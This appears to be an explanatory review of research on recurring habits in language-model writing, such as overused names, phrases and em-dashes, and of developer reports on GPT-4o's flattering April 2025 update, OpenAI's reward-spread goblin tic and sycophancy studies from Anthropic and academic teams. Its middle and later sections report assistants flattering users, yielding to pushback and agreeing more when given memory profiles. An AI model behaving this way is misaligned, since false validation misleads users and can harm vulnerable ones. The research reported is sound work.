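Models reuse character names across stories and languages. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. In the main experiment, each story had to include five things the researchers supplied as pictures or words. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. "Elara", "Elias" and "Leo" were among the five most common names in every language.

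The researchers measure concentration as the probability that two characters, picked at random from a model's stories, have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, the probability is

SR = [c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

The average was 7.3 per cent, about what a writer would produce by picking every name at random from a list of 14. The measure doesn't require a list of suspect names, so it also detects names that have only recently become overused.

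To see which names would replace the usual ones, the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most common names. The ban removed most of the repetition, and the average probability of a match fell to about 1.6 per cent, excluding Llama 3.3, which had seldom named anybody. But names outside the original 20 now accounted for 1.4 percentage points, up from roughly 0.3. Google's Gemma began using "Hemlock", Ministral switched from "Elias" to "Veyra", and a Qwen model switched from "Elara" to "Zog". Llama 3.3 began naming characters and used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. The bans also led models to use more invented names. In English, the share of characters whose names appear in American birth records fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

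A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. The most effective method kept a running count of names. The model wrote its story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names and gave a probability for each. A program chose the most probable set in which no name already belonged to 2 per cent or more of the characters, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch. Matches fell to 0.4 per cent, and the share of real names stayed closer to normal than under the ban. The program had a record of the other responses, which a rater of single responses lacks.

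Readers who saw the stories in pairs hardly noticed the improvement. Three people, including one of the researchers, compared stories without knowing which method had produced them. In eight of the comparisons with ordinary stories, a majority agreed on which names were more natural. They chose the names from the running count in six of those eight, which could easily happen by chance. The test was small, but a reader who sees only two stories can't tell that "Elara" appears in hundreds of others.

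Many other habits of machine fiction appear in nearly all models. *Antislop* (2025) compared the vocabulary of 67 models with human writing and found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overrepresented words for 66 of them. "Voice barely whisper", presumably from "a voice barely above a whisper", was among the 40 most overrepresented three-word patterns for 46. A reader tired of these habits may therefore get little relief from switching to another assistant.

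### "Not X, but Y" in different genres

A sentence pattern is harder to count than a name, because a program has to recognise it in many forms and people use it for good reasons. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied the habit of denying one description and replacing it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical term for correcting oneself for effect.

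Boggia asked three sizes of Claude for short texts in several genres, without mentioning the pattern, and counted how often the pattern appeared per 10,000 words. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if models and people used the pattern equally often.

| Genre | Human | Claude models | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
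| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

In these figures, the models use the pattern more than humans do in speeches and less in informal answers, with no significant difference elsewhere. The excess in speeches came from the two larger models, which used it 37 and 46 times per 10,000 words, while the smallest matched the human rate.

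Boggia treats the results as a first signal. With seven tests, one or two p-values near 0.05 are unremarkable, and neither would survive a strict correction for multiple testing. The samples are also small. Claude's informal answers came to 21 passages of a few hundred words, so a rate of 1.3 probably represents a single use. Even a twofold gap in academic abstracts was not significant, so failing to find a difference in the other genres does not establish that models and people are alike.

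The human speeches include work by Jefferson and Lincoln, and the human arguments come from John Stuart Mill. Texts this old certainly contain no machine writing, but nineteenth-century orators may have corrected themselves more often than modern ones, so a comparison with recent speeches could show a larger excess.

The detector may distort the results more than the age of the texts does. When Boggia tested an Italian version against human judgements, 82 per cent of the passages it flagged in model writing were real examples, but only 17 per cent of those it flagged in human writing were. People often write "not" and "but" close together for ordinary reasons. If the English detector made mistakes at the same rates, the true figures for oratory would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, an elevenfold gap. The figures for informal answers would be close, at 1.1 and 1.4. The Italian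 error rates may not apply to English, and this calculation ignores examples that the detector missed, but the models' apparent shortage of the construction in informal answers could easily be due to the detector's errors.

The human judges in the Italian test did not agree very well either on whether a passage was a real example. Their agreement scored 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues' second measure depends on a similar judgement about whether each use was warranted, so two teams could count the same phrases and report quite different rates of unwarranted use.

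Boggia also tried to reduce the pattern in Italian with a one-line instruction to write affirmatively. The Claude models' average rate fell from 39.6 to 10.9 per 10,000 words in speeches and from 56.9 to 17.2 in arguments. Human rates in Italian are about 14 in speeches and 12 in arguments. The models' new averages are close to these but don't describe any one model, because the two larger models stopped using the pattern entirely and the smallest only halved its use.

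Two other methods also needed no training. Choosing the draft with the fewest uses of the pattern out of six cut the rate by about two-thirds, and having the model rewrite its draft removed the pattern. Boggia also tested adapters, which are small, removable sets of extra weights added to a model. The first was trained on 570 pairs of responses, with the plainer one marked as preferred. It learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but its use of the pattern rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. A second adapter, trained on 797 plain examples for an open Qwen model, cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7. At three-quarters strength, it brought the rate in arguments to the human level, but at one-quarter strength it increased the pattern in promotional writing. Boggia did not measure whether the texts kept their meaning. The first adapter's result is still a reason to doubt that preference pairs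 will remove a tic once raters have learned to dislike it.

### Traces in published writing

Other researchers have looked for the same habits in published text. Kobak, González-Márquez, Horvát and Lause applied the best-known method, excess vocabulary, to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, they fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts that contained it before chat assistants became common, extended the line, and compared it with the actual share in later abstracts.

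Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, applies the method to nearly 400,000 Korean abstracts. A verb meaning "suggest" appears in 21.4 per cent of abstracts from 2026, compared with the 5.3 per cent expected from the earlier trend. If every surplus use comes from a language model, models must have processed at least 16.1 per cent of those abstracts, and possibly more, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that verb. When Lee ran the same calculation on years before ChatGPT, it produced false excesses of at most 2.2 percentage points.

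Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reported Kobak and colleagues' estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of English biomedical abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers, were processed with a language model. The estimate would be too high if researchers had started using the words on their own, and Lee cites a study which found that people said "delve" more often in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT appeared.

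Punctuation has changed too. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports 3.3 times as many em-dashes as before in the discussion sections of medical preprints, after adjusting for length. The increase was larger there than in the results sections of the same papers, which a change in word-processing software would not explain. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that the rate of em-dashes in press releases from the US Congress more than doubled in 2025, while the rate of the shorter en-dash stayed flat. That study failed one of its pre-specified checks, so it presents its interpretation as exploratory.

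Published text is an indirect measure of an assistant's habits. A word's count rises when models use it often, but also when more people use models, and it falls when authors learn to delete it. Lee cites earlier work by Geng and Trotta, who found that "delve" became rarer after people widely discussed it as a sign of machine writing, while less notorious words continued to become more common.

### From one release to the next

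To separate the models' habits from the authors' editing, researchers have to give the same task to older and newer models. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) came closest to this in *Beyond Via*. They had models from four developers revise 2,000 abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and write titles. The models were released between late 2022 and December 2025.

Newer models largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate", but "furthermore" persisted in every model except GPT-5 nano. Newer models such as GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's often used "via" and "beyond" in titles, and both words became more common in real titles from 2025. In real abstracts, "together" first became rarer and then rose quickly, which the researchers attribute to opposite tendencies in older and newer models.

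The comparison is imperfect because some differences between releases may come from the models' size or price rather than their age. The three from OpenAI are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, and none of the models is a current flagship. Revising an abstract is also very different from ordinary conversation.

Lee's Korean data show a similar pattern. The set of overused words changed between 2025 and 2026, and the English words typical of models from 2024 became rarer in the English abstracts of the same articles. Lee also had five models write abstracts. A Korean model released in late 2024 favoured the words that had peaked in journals that year, even though it came from a different developer from the others. This suggests models of the same generation tend to overuse the same words.

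Models' responses have remained similar to one another even as the particular words they overuse have changed. Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had found for older models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time, compared with 90.2 per cent in the older responses, but the models and the wording of the request were different, so this may not be a decline.

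None of these studies tracks a conversational phrase such as "Great question!" through successive versions of a leading assistant, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest releases. Anthropic publishes a related figure, scoring its models from 1 to 10 for unprompted praise, agreement and apology, where lower is better. The average fell from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5, over about 4,000 automated tests each. The score does not measure whether the remaining praise repeats the same few words. Outsiders who count phrases themselves need to record dates as well as model names, because developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. Xiaomi, for example, replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro under the same name three days after launch to reduce repeated actions.

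### Comparing stages of training

Counts from finished assistants cannot show where a habit came from. Boggia suspects that preference training is the main source of "not X, but Y", but concedes that comparing finished models with people cannot settle the question. That would require counting the pattern before and after each stage of training.

Li and colleagues compared base models with preference-trained ones, which makes the repeated passages they found better evidence about training than the later studies of similarity. But the preference-trained models had also learned from example answers, which could have been the source of those passages. Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, identified 21 overused words and looked for causes. According to Boggia, they found no sign that the models' architecture, sampling method or original training text was responsible. Their comparisons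 between models were consistent with a role for preference training but did not establish one.

The training stage that reduces variety most may also differ from model to model. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and co-authors in which some models lost the most variety while learning from examples and others during preference training. They also cite an experiment by Kirk and co-authors in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but made no meaningful difference to the variety of responses to general instructions.

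Many models write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced this combination to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Raters may have helped the pattern persist, but it was already in that model's training data.

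## Two developer reports: the flattering GPT-4o update and the goblins

Outsiders can count how often an assistant shows a habit, but they cannot see which reward favoured it or what the developer's tests showed before release. OpenAI has published some of this information about two faults: the flattery that a ChatGPT update introduced in April 2025, and a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over several models between November 2025 and April 2026.

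### How GPT-4o came to flatter

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. By early May, OpenAI had released five major updates to it, each combining many small training changes that staff had first tested separately. With the April update, the company wanted to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

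OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it initially judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the sycophancy worse.

Changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a correction 0.2 points above an agreeing answer, while the reward from votes scores the agreeing answer 0.3 points above the correction. With weights of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the votes, the correction leads by 0.15 points. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 still leaves the correction ahead by 0.05, so testing that change alone would reveal nothing alarming. A second change of the same size makes both weights 0.5 and puts the agreeing answer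 ahead by 0.05. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, training to the optimum under the original weights would cut the odds of agreement to a twentieth of the base model's, while training under the final weights would multiply them by 2.7.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI gave the simpler explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a firmer conclusion in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They write that the teams that analyzed the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The most direct test would be to train the same update again without the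 votes and compare the two models, but none of these accounts includes such a test.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI had four kinds of check before launch, including a trial with a small share of users, which developers call an A/B test.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on prepared prompts | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
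| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Votes, choices between two answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Long sessions with expert staff | How the model felt to use | Some thought it slightly off |

The gap in the offline tests is the easiest to explain. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. Testing for sycophancy was already possible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

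The A/B result is harder to interpret. These users preferred the new model even though they asked their own questions and, unlike a rater with a single pair of answers, could use it repeatedly. Either they enjoyed the flattery, as experiments on raters' taste for agreement would suggest, or they had not yet seen enough of it to tire of it. The totals could also have hidden a good deal of irritation. If 55 users in 100 slightly prefer a new version and the other 45 can't stand it, the new version wins. Daily return has a similar weakness as a measure of quality, because a person may come back for the compliments.

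The expert testers were the most like regular users, because they had talked to many versions of the model at length and could tell when its manner changed. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more worried about tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had given a more specific warning. It had said that this version felt off, as it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if this discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they leave different impressions of how much OpenAI knew.

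The company relied on a favourable number from users over an unfavourable impression from experts, a decision it later called wrong. Some people inside the company had seen the fault before launch, so raters' inability to see it explains only part of what happened.

### Three days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched the early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

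The complaints came from users who had spent at most a few days with the update. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and they could show one another its replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Asking about a foolish plan could also expose the bakery compliment, but here thousands of other people could read the result. Anyone reading such posts could learn in a few minutes how ChatGPT treated other people's plans. Users also remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, which must have helped them notice the change.

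This pooling of impressions worked less well on the version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and this version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Another sign of trouble in March was a stream of emails to Altman and other executives from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These people were delighted, so their emails would not have counted as complaints. ChatGPT's default model did not become distinctly less validating until GPT-5 in August.

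### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was an expert's impression. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had said little about the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, so it also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

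In May 2025, experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and that dealing with it fully would require substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one change to training: the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy, in conversations resembling real use, and used the score as a reward. On a prepared set of messages, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69 per cent rarer among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying ones.

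The company made these measurements itself and called the figures from real traffic preliminary. If the test and the reward defined sycophancy similarly, some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to satisfy that definition. Still, the reward applied to one response at a time, as do thumbs-up votes, which record only whether the user liked the answer. A rater of single responses can apparently do a lot to reduce sycophancy if the developer asks for a judgement of sycophancy instead of a general preference.

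Later in 2025, OpenAI created a set of tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects that had not moved beyond research in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by then some users had the opposite complaint: they found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff in a message that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

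### Goblins in the metaphors

After the April update, OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. It later offered one called "Nerdy", and in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) the company traced the goblins to the training for that personality.

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI decided to count specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 per cent more often than before the release and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. Without a starting rate, we can't tell how many users would have noticed, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming. Nobody had complained about a particular answer, and OpenAI points out that a single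 "little goblin" can be charming.

A few months later, users and staff noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned goblins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. An average over the whole service would have hidden most of that difference. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercut pretension, which could account for some whimsy but not for the increase in goblins from one model to the next.

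To find out, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared the scores of responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those containing neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with either word higher.

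That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was in each. The comparison also held the task constant but not the rest of the writing. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to promote playfulness. The word itself may have raised the score, or it may have appeared in responses that scored well for other reasons. According to the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, either would be enough to make the word more common.

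OpenAI does not say whether the scores came from people, from a model following written instructions, or from a reward model trained on earlier judgements. The goblins therefore show that a reward for single responses can spread a tic, but not that human raters liked goblins.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also became more common in responses without the prompt. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If goblins doubled in Nerdy responses, for example, they roughly doubled elsewhere, from a much lower level. The formula for the optimal model would not predict this, because it doesn't account for the same network answering every prompt.

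Reusing the model's responses then strengthened the habit. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. Some of the rewarded responses contained goblins, so training on them made the model more likely to mention goblins, and its next batch of responses contained even more. OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most uses of frogs were legitimate.

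This loop can keep a habit going after the reward that started it is gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

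Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction against them to the prompt. Codex's files are public, so outsiders found the instruction. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that it also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the resulting talk prompted OpenAI to explain itself. OpenAI's explanation includes a command that users can run to remove the instruction.

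### Who noticed, and how long a repair took

People who had seen many responses discovered both faults. Expert testers sensed a problem with the GPT-4o update before launch, and users identified it within three days of the rollout. In the goblin case, users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had personally seen several examples suggested which words to count. The November count could measure only tics that someone already suspected, so it could not have found the pigeons, which nobody had thought of.

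OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update quickly because the cause was one recent release and an earlier version was available to restore. It published a tentative diagnosis a week after the rollout. The goblins had accumulated over several models, so no single release was the obvious cause. About four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and by then the next model was already in training. In both cases, the immediate remedy was a change to the system prompt. That takes hours, but OpenAI says, in discussing sycophancy, that changing the prompt affects a model's output less than further training does.

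OpenAI described another tone problem in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), admitting that its previous model could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, with phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." *Entrepreneur* reported that people had complained on Reddit of being treated like children, and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI said such problems don't always show up in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

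OpenAI's own example suggests that such a repair can be narrow. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the old model's answer began by assuring them that they were not broken, a phrase users had complained about. The new model's answer dropped that opening, and OpenAI presented this as the improvement. But the new answer still reassured the user in other words. It said that there was usually nothing wrong with people in this position, added under a later heading that the user might not be the problem, and concluded that it was not a personal failure.

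### Reports from Anthropic

Anthropic has acknowledged a tic with much less explanation. In the spring of 2026, users noticed that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. RTTNews' *Anthropic Explains Claude's 'Go To Bed' Messages As Quirky AI Trait* (2026) reports that users had been complaining for several months when Anthropic's Sam McAllister called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. IBM's *Why is Claude telling you to go to sleep?* (2026) adds that Claude sometimes told McAllister during the day to go to sleep. A rater who sees one such message sent at one in the morning might well reward it as considerate, but a user who also gets it after lunch can tell that it has little to do with the time.

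Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy more systematically. The company took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A model then judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. It rated Claude sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

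Relationships made up 12 per cent of the sample but about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. Anthropic therefore chose to work on them first, although the rate of sycophancy was higher for spirituality. It noticed that people argued back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people argued back. It built artificial conversations with the same kinds of pressure, had Claude write two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's published principles.

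Anthropic tested the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. To avoid sycophancy, it had to depart from what appeared to be its own earlier replies. In conversations about relationships, it was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it cannot attribute the improvement to this training, because many things change between models. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may share some of the faults it was meant to detect.

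This investigation found the fault in a random sample of conversations, while the two OpenAI investigations depended on complaints. A random sample includes conversations that users have little reason to complain about, such as those in which the assistant tells someone that their partner is in the wrong.

### Does release correct what training misses?

An optimist could argue that raters don't need to catch every flaw, because millions of users will. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and by the company's own measure its next major model was much less sycophantic. It eventually found the source of the goblins and built tools that should make similar searches faster. On this view, a release is the last and largest test, and developers have a commercial reason to listen to users.

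Users complain mainly about faults that annoy them, but sycophancy often pleases them, as the emails to OpenAI's executives in March showed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many would have happened with a less agreeable model, but they show why a delay of several months matters more for sycophancy than for goblins.

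Complaints are also a poor way to find fabricated facts. OpenAI measured its progress on factual errors using conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and reported that GPT-5.3 Instant hallucinated 22.5 per cent less on these with web access and 9.6 per cent less without it. Users had to recognise an error to flag it, so an invented paper that nobody looked up would not be included, however many people received it.

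Even a visible tic may be replaced by another. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes what usually happens to a tic in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Users spot it, someone files a bug report and sets up a website to track it, and the next model no longer has it. In the best-known report, from July 2025, a user answered a question from Claude Code with "Yes please" and it replied "You're absolutely right!" This reply was absurd even in isolation, because the user had made no claim that could be right.

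Graphite, a marketing firm, has tried to count the new tics that replace the ones models drop. According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, the firm had recent models write articles from summaries of 10,000 pre-ChatGPT articles, and found 13,000 expressions that were at least twice as common in the models' versions. Claude Opus 5.5 used 99 per cent fewer em-dashes than Opus 5, but it wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. It also mostly replaced "it's not X, it's Y" with "it's more than an X, it's a Y". Graphite's chief AI officer, Greg Druck, says that the total number of tics has stayed about the same.

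The figure of 116 is probably exaggerated, because it is an extreme picked from thousands of expressions. Druck also thinks that Claude's word choice is becoming more human overall while GPT's is becoming less so, so it is hard to say that nothing has improved. Still, the em-dash, the most notorious sign of machine writing, is the one that almost vanished. We would expect this if developers correct the habits people talk about but leave the process that produces them mostly unchanged.

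The published cases are not enough to estimate how many flaws reach users. Developers choose which faults to write about, and OpenAI explained these two when both were already public and embarrassing. Flaws that nobody noticed, or that a company noticed and left, don't get such reports. An outsider who sees ten repaired faults can't tell whether there were ten to begin with or a thousand. A developer could provide better evidence by choosing 100 overused phrases at random when it launches a model and publishing how often each one appears in later releases, including the phrases that nobody had complained about.

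## Studies that follow users through long conversations and over weeks

Complaints show that some regular users notice an assistant's faults, but not how many users never notice them or stop minding. To find that out, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks. Over those weeks, the assistant may behave differently as it learns more about the user, and the user may come to like its manner more or less.

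### Pressure within one conversation

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to a position when a user keeps objecting. They wrote 500 five-turn conversations and ran them with 17 models. In 100 of the conversations, the model had to defend one side of a debate while the user repeated the same disagreement word for word, without giving a reason. In another 200, the user's question assumed a stereotype, and in the remaining 200 it assumed a false belief. The user then pressed the point, for example by citing personal experience.

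GPT-4o judged every reply. The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the average number of turns, out of five, before the model gave way.

| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

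Newer models have since replaced all of these. Apart from the smallest, the tested models hardly changed position when a user merely disagreed, but they did much worse when the user's mistake was hidden in the question. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When asked directly about false beliefs they had failed to challenge, the models recognised 51 to 75 per cent of them as false.

These averages don't show that the models failed because users persisted. GPT-4o would score about 2.9 on false beliefs if it passed all five turns in 58 per cent of conversations and failed at the first reply in the rest. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary chat models tended to fail at once, while models trained to reason at length failed more gradually. A rater who knew the facts could catch an immediate failure in a single response, but would need the whole conversation to catch a gradual one.

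Hong and colleagues conclude that training a base model into an assistant amplifies sycophancy, but in the debates this holds mainly for small models. When the first reply took the assigned side, the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model kept to that side after one objection 94 per cent of the time, and its trained version 45 per cent. With the largest Qwen model, the trained version kept to its side more often than the base model, 100 per cent of the time against 89. The base models also tended to repeat the same output turn after turn, which a judge could easily mistake for firmness.

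*FIGS* (2026), which presents a newer test, points out that the user in these conversations never gives a good reason to change position. A model that ignores all arguments would therefore do very well. Judging each reply separately also misses a model that softens a little at every turn without ever changing sides. *SPINE* (2026) applies pressure for up to 25 turns, with each challenge written in response to the model's last reply. But few people argue with an assistant for that long. Over weeks of ordinary use, a user influences the assistant mostly through what it remembers about her.

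### What memory does to agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) draws on about two weeks of real use by 38 students in the United States. Each student had one continuous chat with GPT 4.1 Mini and asked it whatever they would normally ask an assistant. They asked 90 questions on average.

The researchers then took ten quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the quarrels so that any of the students might plausibly have been involved, and then gave them to five models. The models saw each quarrel alone, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student drawn from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person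 had done anything wrong. The changes in this table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

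A developer who tested Gemini with each quarrel in an empty chat would find it sycophantic 30 per cent of the time. On these estimates, the rate would be about 75 per cent for a student with a memory profile. Repeating the empty-chat test would not reveal the difference, because none of the runs would include the profile.

Suppose the woman with the bakery plan has discussed it with her assistant for weeks. Her profile might record that she is ambitious, has saved for years and feels that her family doesn't support her. When she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her brother about money, the assistant has this profile and an instruction to tailor its answer to her. All its information about the family came from her, and taking her side is an easy way to tailor the answer. Raters could penalise this agreement if the developer showed them the profile. A rater who saw only the question and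 the answer would not know that the assistant might have answered a stranger differently.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may matter more than anything the model knows about the student. The length of the context may matter too. When they filled it with unrelated, machine-written conversations containing no personal details, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, did not become significantly more sycophantic with either kind of student data.

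The sizes of the changes are uncertain. The regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, so the figures in the table strictly describe only the eight students who were neither. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, but such differences could easily go undetected in a sample this small. They also discarded 38 per cent of the chat histories for Llama because it had responded to them with gibberish. They built the memory profiles themselves, because developers don't give outsiders access to their products' memory systems.

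The students also rated short explanations of political topics that a model had written with and without their chat history. Having the history did not by itself bring the explanations closer to a student's views, but they were closer when the model had guessed those views accurately. In 48 per cent of pairs, the students thought that one version matched their views better than the other. They could compare the two because they saw both, whereas a regular user sees only the version written for her.

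### Warmth loses some of its appeal

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long trial with 2,028 UK adults to find out whether people tire of an assistant's manner, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion, claims to have had personal experiences and signs of personal interest in the user. The coldest version was formal and distant.

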